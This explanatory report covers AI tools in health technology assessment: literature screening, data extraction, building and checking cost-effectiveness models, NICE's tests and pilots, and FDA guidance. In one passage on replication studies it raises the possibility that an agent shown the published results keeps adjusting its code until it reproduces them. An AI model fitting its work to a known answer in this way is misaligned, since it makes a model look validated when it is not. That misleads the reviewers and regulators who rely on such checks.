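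In the pancreatic cancer study, the AI replaced one of two abstract screeners. It included 251 records, compared with 89 in the human-only review. Because a person also screened every record and people made the final decisions, 85 papers went forward, only four fewer than in that review. The platform had no dedicated function for screening full texts, so the researchers improvised one, which found 17 of the 61 relevant papers. They think the workaround very likely caused this poor result, which is plausible, but it also shows how badly a tool can perform on a task it wasn't designed for.

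In the live reviews, extraction by AI followed by a human check was slightly more accurate than extraction by people alone. It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly a working week over the 63 studies. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. The AI-assisted figures include only the errors that remained after a person had checked the output.

Most of the remaining errors were omissions. About 99% of the values the AI-assisted process produced were right, but it found only 89.4% of the values it should have, compared with 86.5% for people alone. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) also found high precision but poor recall in models extracting data for meta-analyses. Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%.

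Omissions give the checker the same problem as the discarded abstracts, on a smaller scale. The checker can find a wrong number by comparing each filled cell with the paper, but a missing result is harder to find because they have to search the paper for something that isn't in the table. Fixing the table's layout in advance, with a cell for every outcome at every time point, helps because an empty cell at least prompts someone to look.

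Numbers need the closest checking. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) concluded that its system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not yet replace one for numerical data. In the pancreatic cancer study, a quarter of the AI's cost extractions were incorrect, compared with 9% for patient characteristics. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues suggest this is because papers report costs inconsistently, so extracting them takes some interpretation. A paper might give the cost per month, per admission or per patient, and might not state which year's prices it used.

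They found no hallucinations, which they attribute to the tool working only from the papers supplied to it. However, a real cost taken from the wrong column can distort an ICER as much as an invented one, and it looks more convincing. Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones now available, so current error rates may be lower.

Some of the larger claims about the benefits of people working with AI have little evidence behind them. Fleurence and Chhatwal cite a finding that working with AI raised screening recall by over 70% and cut screening time by more than 40%. The finding comes from an experiment in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, in which two participants picked the 10 most likely studies from lists of 100. Reviewers don't normally have to pick a fixed number of studies, and a measured difference between two people's performances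 could easily be due to chance.

AI can also check what people have extracted, with mixed results so far. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a human extraction of ten documents and had a model review it. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells that were wrong because the researchers had swapped rows or columns. It also approved three of four passages of random text, and for two of them it cited a page where the text supposedly appeared.

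A page reference is therefore useful only if someone checks the page. As with IQWiG's two readers, it would probably be better to have the model extract the data again without seeing the first version, and have a person examine the differences.

### Whose decisions count as the truth

Researchers need correct answers to score a tool against, and the easiest source is a finished review, because the studies its reviewers included can count as relevant. Cao and colleagues did this for screening, and Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used a human-only review as the benchmark throughout. But reviewers miss studies, so some of the answers will be wrong.

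Suppose again that 100 studies are relevant and the human reviewers found 87 of them. An AI tool finds 83 of those 87, so its measured sensitivity is 95%. If it also finds 10 of the 13 studies that the reviewers missed, its true sensitivity is 93%, and the scoring counts those 10 studies as false alarms. If it finds only two of the 13, its true sensitivity is 85%, but its measured sensitivity is still 95%. Scoring a tool as if the reviewers made no mistakes can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

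When Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may have been too recent for the originals, but Fleurence and Chhatwal point out that the original reviewers had also missed some eligible studies. They give the example of a review of immune-enhancing nutrition before surgery, for which the system identified five more studies. The original review had found no clear effect on time in hospital, but the new analysis found that patients went home about a day earlier.

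Even within a single review, a model's measured sensitivity can depend on which human decisions it is compared with. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a living (continually updated) review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The model kept every study in the final review, a sensitivity of 100%. Measured against the records that people had kept at the abstract stage, its sensitivity ranged from 58% to 100%. Since the model missed none of the final studies, people must later have rejected every record that lowered its score.

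In adjudication, somebody who doesn't know which answer came from the AI compares the competing answers with the paper. This is a better source of truth, but it takes more work. Adjudicators still have to use judgement, as Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge they did when classifying errors. If adjudicators look only at disagreements, they will also miss any mistake that the person and the AI both made.

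Another option is to compare models with one another. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) did this with a dataset drawn from 536 computer simulations of COVID-19. Where two language models agreed with each other more than with the human record, the researchers suspected inconsistencies in the human record. Such agreement is a good reason to recheck the source paper, but it doesn't prove the human record wrong, because models trained on much the same text may misread a paper in the same way.

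In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Tulane University professor Lizheng Shi argues for judging these reviews by whether their process is credible and transparent, not solely by their outcomes. People already tolerate some error when humans do all the work, and Shi thinks a well-documented, transparent process can reasonably serve as the gold standard.

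Readers of a conventional review rarely know how many studies it missed, and they trust it largely because two people followed a recognised procedure. But a team can report every step of a process that misses a third of the relevant studies, and the ELEVATE-GenAI checklist has the same limitation. To learn how much an AI tool misses, somebody still has to test it against more reliable answers, which need not be the decisions of one earlier team.

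Published reviews are also flawed as tests because a model may have been trained on them. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz ask their audience to compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without seeing it. Testing a model within an ongoing review, as Gartlehner and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem because nobody has published the answers yet.

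### The RAISE guidance

More than 30 authors from organisations that produce reviews contributed to RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, they released a first version in September 2024 and expanded it into three papers in 2025. The papers cover recommendations for each role, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them.

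The position statement by Flemyng and colleagues applies RAISE to people who write reviews for the four organisations. Reviewers remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They have to show that AI won't compromise the review's rigour, keep its use under human oversight, and report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement, such as deciding whether a study is eligible, extracting data, rating bias or drafting a summary of the evidence. They generally don't have to report using AI to correct spelling. HTA bodies could use this distinction to answer the technology companies' complaint that disclosure rules will cover trivial uses.

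To choose a tool, reviewers work through five groups of questions, which Flemyng and Lenkewitz call the responsible handover framework:

- What is the tool for, and does that match the task?
- Where did its training and testing data come from?
- Has somebody validated it, and does it perform well enough?
- Does the team have the skills to use it?
- Are its terms, documentation and legal position acceptable?

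The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, or not proceed. Reasons for caution include no published validation in a relevant setting, performance claims based only on the developer's own tests, and no way to audit the outputs. Another is a licence that lets the developer train models on users' uploads, which is a concern for anyone handling a confidential submission.

The guidance also distinguishes validation from verification. Validation means showing that a tool performs well on the review in question, and Thomas and Hair call for it when AI screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality. Verification means checking that the outputs are correct, and they call for it when AI drafts text or translates a search query. Verification is not enough for selecting studies. In the screening example, checking the 1,085 selections would not show whether any of the 8,915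 discards should have been kept.

Reviewers often lack the evidence they need to check AI that selects published studies and extracts data from them. *Large language models for systematic reviews*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, found that published studies reported good performance but rarely included safeguards that readers could verify.

Nor is there any consensus on what counts as good enough. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues aimed for a recall above 70%, which in the screening example would allow a tool to lose 29 of the 100 relevant studies. Cochrane is stricter in its own planned evaluation of AI tools, which Gartlehner describes in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. The study, known as CESAR, compares human-only, AI-assisted and fully automated work in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It begins with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. (RTI International,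 one of Gartlehner's employers, has an equity stake in the second, which Gartlehner discloses.)

CESAR's stopping rules drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, with a separate limit on major errors. The human-only teams in the 2025 extraction study found 86.5% of the values, so they would have been dropped too if CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way. This suggests that human extraction deserves the same scrutiny, though it doesn't mean the limits are wrong.

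Cochrane's groups differ on how much people should delegate to AI. The group that sets methods for rapid reviews, which save time by simplifying the usual steps, tells authors not to fully automate any step. It also makes a human reviewer responsible for verifying all AI outputs. If "all outputs" includes the abstracts the AI rejects, somebody has to read all 10,000 abstracts, and AI can only be a second reader. Flemyng and Lenkewitz are more permissive. In their example, a tool may make the decisions on abstracts itself if it performs acceptably and flags disagreements, and if people can audit every decision.

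The stricter reading seems the safer default for a submission that will affect what a health system pays for a drug, at least until a team has validated its tool on a large enough set of relevant studies. Following it would lose much of the saving in screening but keep the time saved in extraction, because a person was already checking the AI's work in those trials.

### Judgements that stay with experts

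Cao and colleagues found that otto-SR's bias ratings for randomised trials agreed closely with adjudicated human ratings, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for studies of diagnostic tests was 0.74. Any argument for leaving the final rating to people therefore needs a reason other than poor AI performance.

The importance of a flaw in a trial depends on how somebody will use the result. If patients knew which drug they were taking, that is unlikely to distort a count of deaths, but it could easily affect how they answer a quality-of-life questionnaire, and so the weights in the QALY calculation. The reviewer needs to decide which results the flaw affects, in which direction and by how much, and then defend that view to an assessment group. An AI rating is a useful starting point when the relevant passages are attached, because a rating of "low risk" alone gives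 the reviewer nothing to examine.

Deciding whether trials are similar enough to pool is harder still. Suppose a drug cut the death rate by 40% in a trial of newly diagnosed patients, but by only 10% in a trial of patients for whom two earlier treatments had failed. A standard meta-analysis that weighted the trials equally would report a cut of about 27%. The arithmetic would be correct, but the figure would describe neither group. If the NHS planned to use the drug only after two other treatments had failed, the pooled figure would greatly overstate its benefit.

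AI can list how the trials differ in patient age, dose, previous treatment and length of follow-up, and a checker can compare each entry with the papers. Whether those differences should prevent pooling their results depends on how the disease behaves and which patients would get the drug. Experts can disagree about that, so they need to record their reasons.

Thomas and Hair write that "summarisation is not synthesis". A language model can write a fluent paragraph reporting that one trial found a large benefit and another a small one, but someone still has to decide how much to trust each trial and which of them applies to the patients in the NICE scope. Cochrane's rapid-review group expects more fully automated reviews that look sound but lack this critical evaluation. An assessment group that suspects it has received one could ask the company why it pooled two particular trials and who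 made that decision.

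## Checking AI that builds and tests cost-effectiveness models

A cost-effectiveness model uses thousands of formulas to combine the result of a systematic review with costs, quality-of-life weights, and assumptions about the years after the trial. AI can now turn a written specification into a working model in under half an hour, and it can test models that people built. Experts have good ways of checking the calculations, but assumptions take more effort to check, partly because a model with a bad assumption still runs normally.

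### How a model is made

Analysts begin with the model's structure. In a Markov model, a common type, patients move between a fixed set of health states. Suppose 1,000 patients start with stable disease, and each year 10% of the stable patients get worse and 5% die. After one year, 850 are stable, 100 are worse and 50 have died. If the quality-of-life weights are 0.8 for stable disease and 0.5 for worse disease, that year yields 850 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5 = 730 QALYs. The model repeats this calculation for each later year and does the same for costs. It also discounts both, so a cost or QALY counts for less the further in the future it falls. Cancer models often use a different structure, the partitioned survival model, which calculates the share of patients in each state from survival curves.

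The model also needs inputs, such as a patient's yearly chance of getting worse. Nobody may have measured these figures, so analysts often take them from published papers or ask experts, as *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) explains. Models that use these first estimates rarely reproduce what happens to real patients. Analysts therefore calibrate the model, adjusting the uncertain inputs until the outputs match known figures such as deaths by age group.

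Somebody then writes the code, usually in Excel and sometimes in a programming language such as R. Internal validation then tests the model against criteria fixed in advance, and external validation compares its results with data not used to build it. Finally, sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. The example drug's ICER is £25,000 per QALY gained, but if its 6.0 QALYs could be anything from 5.9 to 6.1, the ICER could range from £33,300 down to £20,000.

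Each step combines computation with judgement:

| Step | Computation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Laying out the states and the routes between them | Which states matter, and which treatments to compare |
| Inputs | Copying figures, converting units, fitting curves | Which source to use, and how long the benefit lasts |
| Code | Turning the specification into formulas | What to do where the specification is silent |
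| Validation | Running tests and comparing results | Whether a mismatch with outside data is an error |
| Sensitivity analysis | Rerunning the model with other values | Which values and structures are plausible |

Coding a cost-effectiveness model takes judgement because specifications have gaps. One might state that patients stop treatment when their disease gets worse, but not whether the NHS still pays for that month's supply. A human programmer would probably ask a colleague about the important gaps, but a language model may fill them without flagging it. CADTH (now Canada's Drug Agency) expects modellers to describe and justify a model's scope, structure and assumptions, which they can't do for a choice they don't know about.

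### Why small errors matter

Suppose an AI tool rebuilds the example model with the right figures for the old drug, but makes the new drug's cost 10% too high and its QALYs 1% too low.

ICER = (£33,000 − £20,000) / (5.94 − 5.6) = £13,000 / 0.34 ≈ £38,200 per QALY gained

The drug's ICER has moved from the bottom of NICE's range to above the top. It would have risen only to about £27,800 if the same percentage errors had affected both drugs, because most of the error would have cancelled out. A reviewer therefore needs to know how accurate the difference between the treatments is, and accurate totals are weak evidence that the difference is accurate.

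In *Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Agent-Based AI Tool Claude Code for Rapid Replication* (2026), Imre, Németh and Nagy asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to rebuild a published model of a Swedish dementia prevention programme from the original paper and its supplement. The rebuild took less than an hour and cost under $2. The replica's estimate for usual care was 8.649 QALYs per person, compared with 8.636 in the original. That gap of 0.013 is tiny relative to the total, but it is about 30% of the programme's benefit, which was 0.043 QALYs per person. The error happened to affect both sides of the comparison almost equally, so the replica's estimate of the benefit was 0.044.

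Hirst and Yakob gave two published models to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, presented at ISPOR's European conference in November 2026. Both language models matched the published total QALYs almost exactly, but the small errors in the totals did not always cancel when one was subtracted from another to get the QALY gain. In two versions of a cancer model, GPT-5.5 produced only 87.3% and 82.5% of the published gain. The larger shortfall would cut the example drug's gain from 0.4 to 0.33 QALYs and raise its ICER to about £30,300.

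A commercial tool showed the same pattern across seven models, four of which its developers had written as test cases. In *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, Amdahl and Grindley reported average errors of 0.1% for QALYs and 0.6% for costs. The average error in net monetary benefit, which converts QALYs into money and subtracts the costs, was 2.0%, and the worst was 19%. A claim that an AI replica is "99% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which output was measured.

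### What happened when NICE tried it

NICE's HTA Lab tries out new methods away from live appraisals. For NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (October 2025), the lab worked with two specialist firms on three tests. In one, AI adapted a model to another country; in another, it rebuilt a model from an outline; and in the third, it ran a checklist of tests on a finished model.

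Value Analytics Labs, which did the adaptation, started from a US model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and had its own tool rebuild the model from the published report. The replica gave $360,000 per QALY gained, over 50% more than the original's $236,000, probably because the two models applied their disease-stage multipliers to different age-specific costs. The firm still judged the replica fit for purpose, because the aim was to adapt a model, and went on to the next step.

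Five inputs then changed: the discount rate, the background death rate, costs, quality-of-life weights and the speed of disease progression. Experts oversaw the choice of inputs, and the tool found UK sources for them and updated the code. The UK version gave £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether quality of life could vary with age. NICE's draft guidance on lecanemab gave lower figures. Some difference was to be expected because the two models were built differently, but NICE lacked the information to identify the causes.

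This result is hard to count as a success. The tool built the UK version on a replica that was already quite inaccurate, so any mistake in the replica could have carried over. The inaccuracy made no practical difference here because all these figures are far above NICE's range, but a similar error could easily decide the outcome for a drug near that range. According to NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025), which records three workshops on the tests, nobody had set an accuracy threshold in advance, and the firm did not formally measure its error rate or the time spent on corrections.

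Estima Scientific rebuilt a Markov model from NICE's guideline on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms. The firm first wrote an outline in Word and put the inputs into a spreadsheet, so people had already done the conceptual work. Its software then instructed a language model to write the R code in small pieces, run each piece and check that the result made sense. The whole run took 24 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

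GPT-4o failed to run the model. Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Sonnet 3.7, but the conclusion about cost-effectiveness was the same. This can happen because the ICER is a ratio, so it changes little when costs and QALYs are all wrong by a similar percentage. In the example, the ICER would still be £25,000 if all the costs and QALYs were 23% too high, but it would be £42,250 if only the new drug's cost were 23% too high.

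A person who checked the code line by line found three errors in 1,500 lines. Estima attributes most of the deviation to the AI making different assumptions and taking different modelling approaches from the human developers, so correcting only the three errors would have left most of the gap in place. The software also wrote a technical report listing its assumptions. People at the workshop praised the report's clarity but noticed that it left out one major assumption. It also did not justify the ones it included.

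The language models in these tests are now several generations old, and the 2026 replications came much closer to their originals. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Imre and colleagues, like Hirst and Yakob, supplied the publication itself, which normally contains the results, whereas Estima supplied only an outline and inputs. An agent that can see the published results may keep adjusting its code until it reproduces them, and a company modelling a new drug has no published results to give it.

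Much of the evidence also comes from firms with a commercial interest in it. NICE's team found 25 studies on generative AI in economic evaluation, and *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI* reports that over 90% were conference abstracts from commercial authors. Most of the 2026 results are also conference abstracts from companies.

### Testing the formulas

Reviewers can test a model without reading its code by giving it extreme inputs and seeing whether it responds as it should. NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) has 14 such tests, including these:

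- Set all costs to zero. Every cost result should be £0.
- Set all quality-of-life weights to 1. Total QALYs should equal total years of life.
- Make the treatments equally effective. Health results should be equal, apart from the effects of side effects.
- Set mortality to zero. Nobody should die.
- Raise the starting age. Total years of life should fall.

If the model still produces deaths when mortality is set to zero, someone has probably typed a death rate directly into a formula. Most of the checklist's expected results follow from logic, but a few depend on the disease. According to the checklist, a more effective drug should raise the total cost for patients who take it. This makes sense if they live longer and stay on treatment, but a drug that prevents hospital admissions might well lower the total.

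In NICE's third test, Value Analytics Labs automated this checklist for an Excel model of asthma treatment. A Python program changed the inputs and recorded the new results, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether each result matched the checklist's expected result. The asthma model passed 12 of the 14 items. One item, on side effects, was not run because the model included none for the treatment. The remaining item involved setting all quality-of-life weights to zero, and o4-mini correctly reported that QALYs had not fallen to zero. The person setting up the test had forgotten to reset some weights that varied by age and sex. The model passed this item after the set-up was corrected.

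That was a good catch, but the test shows little about how many errors the tool would miss. Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues acknowledge in *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* (2025) that the asthma model had already passed NICE's quality checks. A tool that approved everything would therefore have agreed with the human checkers on every item. To measure what a checker misses, researchers have to put errors into a model and count how many the checker finds.

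Several teams presented such studies in November 2026. Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues planted 40 errors in two large spreadsheets and gave each checker up to five hours (*Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*). Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a cancer model with about 91,000 formula cells (*Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*). They first tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 72 copies with one error each, then on one copy with all 72. Pandey, Kaur and Singh spread 120 errors over 25 models and used three experienced modellers as the reference standard (*Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*).

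| Study | Checker | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The firm's own AI agent | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Two senior health economists | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A general language model | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Ribes and colleagues, one error at a time | Claude Opus 4.8, majority of three rounds | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Ribes and colleagues, all errors together | Claude Opus 4.8, majority of three rounds | 33 of 72 (46%) |
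| Pandey and colleagues | The firm's own AI agent | 88% of 120 |

The economists would normally have days for this work, and Srivastava and colleagues attribute their poor score to time pressure. The result is still somewhat relevant to real appraisals, where assessment groups also work to deadlines. The firm was testing its own product, although a blinded panel did the scoring.

The general language model in that study could read the spreadsheet but not run it, and it found only two of the ten errors that show up when the spreadsheet recalculates. The agent found nine. Letting AI run the spreadsheet therefore seems to matter a great deal. Only 31% of the general model's flags were correct, which implies about 40 false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. Some cited references that did not exist.

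A real submission probably contains more than one error and fewer than 72, so performance on it should fall between the two figures from Ribes and colleagues. Repeating the review helps. When they counted an error as found if any of the three rounds had flagged it, the share found rose to 89% for single errors and 71% for all 72 together. It would also be sensible to correct the errors found in the first pass before running the check again, since the check found a larger share of errors when there were fewer of them.

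The 14 errors that Claude missed in the single-error test are more informative than the score. In every case the altered cell held a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some had the wrong units, and others could be found only by checking a source document that Claude didn't have. Extreme-value tests miss these errors too. If an analyst types 14.2 months of survival where the trial report gives 12.4, the model still shows no costs when all cost inputs are set to zero and no deaths when mortality is set to zero.

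The same weakness appeared in a study that used AI throughout. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence as a Co-Developer of Health Economic Models*, Sarkar, Patel and Cook set up three AI agents to compare two drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. One gathered evidence, another built the model and the last checked it. The checking agent found and resolved 12 problems, such as rows of probabilities that did not add up to one. People then found invalid references and wrongly extracted inputs in the first agent's work. The checking agent's task was to review the model's structure and calculations, which would not reveal an invalid reference.

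The best results so far come from AstraZeneca. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, by Verhoek, Serip and Zhang, compared an AI agent with human checkers on four industry models. The agent found every major and moderate problem the people had flagged, and some they had missed, for $1 to $15 per model. But the researchers planted no errors, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both the agent and the people missed.

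Together, these studies strongly support running an AI check on every model before a person reads it. The person can then spend more time comparing inputs with their sources. Line-by-line reading is still worthwhile for the formulas that most affect the result, and NICE strongly recommends it for AI-generated code, as it would for a human-built model.

### Rebuilding the model independently

A second analyst can also check a model by rebuilding it from the specification without seeing the first version. If the two versions give different results, at least one has a problem, and tracing the difference usually reveals it. Companies rarely have time to build everything twice, but AI can produce a second version quickly.

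Hirst and Yakob's study shows how this could work, although they designed it to compare language models. For a model of pain treatment, Claude reproduced the published costs to within about 0.1%. GPT-5.5 underestimated the cost of one drug by about 10% and the other by about 18% because it misread the inputs for treatment duration. An analyst with both versions but no published answer would have seen that the costs disagreed and traced the difference to treatment duration.

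The second version needs to be as independent as possible. Even two different language models may misread a sentence in the same way, as they can when extracting data, and neither will detect an important side effect missing from the specification. People at NICE's workshops were also concerned that AI used to adapt old cost-effectiveness models may copy analysts' past mistakes into new submissions.

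### Signing off the assumptions

In the study by Pandey and colleagues, the AI agent most often missed errors that required structural judgement, such as an inappropriate forecast of survival beyond the trial or a badly specified pathway for the comparator. These are also the errors most likely to change a decision. Someone who knows the disease has to look at the survival curve and judge whether, say, 30% of patients could plausibly be alive in ten years.

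Reviewers check cost-effectiveness models with a list of assumptions that gives each one's source, the alternatives and the name of whoever accepted it. They should be able to find every entry in the code. Somebody also has to search the code for assumptions that aren't on the list, such as the one missing from Estima's technical report, and this second check matters more for AI-built models. Workshop participants warned that generative AI may supply a plausible value where data are missing.

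External validation needs the same kind of judgement. In *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2026), an AI system spent an hour validating a model and found that its ICER was $10,228 per QALY, while a published study had reported $42,200 to $44,138. Most of the gap arose because the two analyses had used different kinds of US drug price. Software can find a fourfold difference and trace it to one cell, but it takes people who know about the contract to determine which price the health system will actually pay.

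AI can also help reviewers by testing far more assumptions. Analysts usually try only a few alternative structures because each one takes time to program. In *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues had AI build over 100 variants of two published models and assess whether each gave plausible results. Two health economists reviewed the work and found it highly accurate. The study comes from Estima, NICE's partner in the rebuild. A committee that saw all the variants would learn whether the drug was good value under most reasonable assumptions or only under the company's.

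However, a company could use the same method to generate 100 versions and submit the most favourable one. Workshop participants pointed out that such cherry-picking would be hard to detect. An assessment group could ask for the full set and the company's reasons for its choice, but it would have to know that the set existed.

### What NICE recommends

The HTA Lab drew up 19 principles from its tests, its literature review and the workshops. They are advisory, and the lab's work does not count as NICE guidance, though NICE plans to add them to its position statement on AI. Many are general, such as promoting responsible use. The useful ones are in the detail of NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025):

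- **Match oversight to risk.** Organisations should put people at the critical stages, with expertise that fits each stage, and use a diagram to show which tasks people did and which AI did.
- **Submit a standard model too.** While the methods are new, companies should consider sending a conventional model alongside the AI-assisted one.
- **Keep an audit log.** It should record prompts, changes, and data sources that the team considered and then dropped.
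- **Decide in advance what to measure.** The measures should include accuracy, error rate and human checking time, and the comparison should be with typical human error as well as with perfection.
- **Break up the work.** Teams should give AI small tasks, check the intermediate results, and record which prompt and version produced each one.

The audit log is the best defence against cherry-picking if it includes discarded models as well as discarded data. The standard model would be the most informative safeguard but also the most expensive, because a company that builds one by hand saves nothing by using AI. It makes sense for a first submission or a new type of model, and NICE suggests it only for the early phase of adoption.

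NICE lists adapting, updating and validating models among the tasks to try first, but says the value of AI in building complex models is uncertain. The 2026 results support the emphasis on validation. They give less support to the claim that AI can adapt models accurately with minimal human involvement, which fits poorly with NICE's own Alzheimer's test.

The outline for a November 2026 ISPOR panel, *Can Agentic AI Deliver HTA-Ready Health Economic Models?*, asked whether an AI-generated model that passes the standard checks should count as equal to a human-built model that passes them. It also asked where human oversight is essential and where it is "performative". Equal treatment seems fair for the calculations, because a formula is right or wrong whoever wrote it. But the company must also be able to explain the model when the assessment group sends questions, and passing the checks does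 not show that anyone at the company can do so.

### The cost of checking, and who will be able to do it

NICE reports large time savings, but none of its three tests measured how long people spent checking. Estima's software wrote 1,500 lines of code in 24 minutes, but an economist who spent one minute on each line would need 25 hours to check them. The firm also spent about three months developing the software, so it would save time overall only if it were used for many models.

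Later studies fill in part of this gap. Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models*, recorded 68.5 hours of work on a new cancer model and a pricing tool, with AI helping at most stages. They estimated that conventional work would have taken 160 hours, so the 57% saving depends on how good that estimate is. The longest single task was forecasting survival, at 13 hours. The study left accuracy and the amount of quality assurance required to future research. Pandey and colleagues reported that verification took nine minutes with their agent and 6.2 hours with experts, but the nine minutes is the agent's running time and doesn't include the time someone needs to read its report and decide which flags are right.

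Some workshop participants feared heavy scrutiny would cancel out the savings from using AI, and they debated whether to check its work line by line or just compare its results with those of humans. They also thought the time needed to correct errors would be hard to measure. Without that figure, though, nobody can tell whether AI saves time overall or moves the work from the company that builds the model to the assessment group that checks it.

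The other worry is that too few economists will be able to check these models in ten years. Economists learn to spot bad models largely by building models themselves, including flawed ones. Workshop participants warned that if AI takes over the junior work, future experts may never get that experience. Researchers have measured a loss of skill in some clinicians who work with AI, but for health economists such a loss is still mostly a prediction.

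One small experiment gives it some support. White, Shah and Milev, in *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, had a single analyst rebuild the same model twice with AI, once by delegating the whole job and once by specifying and taking charge of each component. The two versions agreed to within 1% on incremental cost-effectiveness. In a quiz without access to the code, the analyst scored 66% on the delegated version and 82.5% on the other. The analyst also made 14 unverified claims about how the delegated version's code behaved, compared with one for the other version.

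This can't establish much, because there was only one analyst, who knew which version was which, and AI graders marked the quiz. But the result is believable, and it suggests that the person who will defend a model should direct its construction piece by piece. White and colleagues think the quick, delegated version is still useful for verifying results. A junior economist could therefore build the main model with AI's help and have a separate AI produce the independent rebuild.

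### NICE's pilots

In October 2025 NICE wrote that, as far as it knew, no company had yet presented it with an economic model developed using generative AI. In its 2026/27 delivery plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE says it believes industry is already using AI for several HTA tasks. Both can be true if companies use AI for only parts of the work, or don't disclose it. NICE plans to produce a best-practice framework for AI methods by March 2027.

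NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes two pilots that the HTA Lab has set up. In the first, a company will prepare an AI-assisted version of a submission from a past appraisal. The company may use AI to design, build, validate and document the model, and to generate scenarios, but not for the systematic review. In the second, an external assessment group will critique an AI-assisted submission using its standard process. The lab will examine whether the group can reproduce the results, which errors it detects and how much human involvement the work requires. Both pilots run alongside normal methods and cannot affect published guidance. NICE lists the project as current and has reported no results. The expected outputs include a transparency checklist for submissions that use AI.

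A past submission is convenient because the lab can compare the AI-assisted version with the original. But NICE publishes committee papers for many appraisals, so a language model may have been trained on the original submission and the assessment group's criticisms of it. Because the first pilot excludes the systematic review, it also won't test the transfer of figures from papers into the cost-effectiveness model, which is where people had to correct the AI's work in the study by Sarkar and colleagues.

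The second pilot could answer the more important question, especially if the lab plants some errors first. Without planted errors, the lab will learn which errors the assessment group found but not how many it missed. The lab could plant a few coding mistakes, an undocumented assumption, and an input that differs from its source by a believable amount, then record how many the group catches in the time a real appraisal allows.

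## Deciding whether an AI output can support a drug approval

AI may also have produced some of the evidence a company sends to a regulator to get a drug approved. HTA delegates at the January 2025 forum wanted oversight in proportion to risk, which is hard without a way to rate that risk. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for drug companies published the same month, provides a method for doing so.

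Under its guidance, the FDA assesses whether an AI model is credible for a particular context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a defined question, rather than whether it is trustworthy in general. A model may predict side effects well enough to help a doctor plan check-ups but not well enough to decide who gets them. The guidance isn't binding, and a company may take another approach if it complies with the law.

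### What the FDA covers and what it leaves out

The FDA's draft applies to AI that produces information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its examples cover most of a drug's life and include predicting how the body will process a drug, analysing data from digital devices to assess a trial's outcomes, handling reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale, and choosing manufacturing conditions.

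The FDA's guidance leaves out drug discovery. The FDA doesn't explain why, but a molecule that AI picked still has to go through the same trials as any other, so a poor choice mostly wastes the company's money.

The FDA's guidance also excludes operational uses, such as allocating staff or writing a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition is easy to apply to a staffing tool but harder to apply to a writing tool. A language model that turns a results table into a chapter doesn't change the study, but if it writes 14.2 months where the table has 12.4, the FDA's reviewers may read the wrong figure first. They usually have the trial's patient-level data and can recalculate the figure, which a NICE committee can't do. Companies that are unsure whether the guidance covers a use should ask the agency early.

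### The seven steps

A company that follows the draft works through these steps:

1. **Question of interest.** It states the specific question, decision or concern that the AI model will address.
2. **Context of use.** It describes what the model does, how people will use the output, and whether other evidence will help answer the question.
3. **Model risk.** It rates how likely the output is to contribute to a wrong decision that does harm, and how serious the harm would be.
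4. **Credibility plan.** It decides what evidence would justify trusting the model for that use.
5. **Execution.** It carries out the plan.
6. **Documentation.** It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. **Adequacy.** The company or the FDA judges whether the model is good enough for that context of use.

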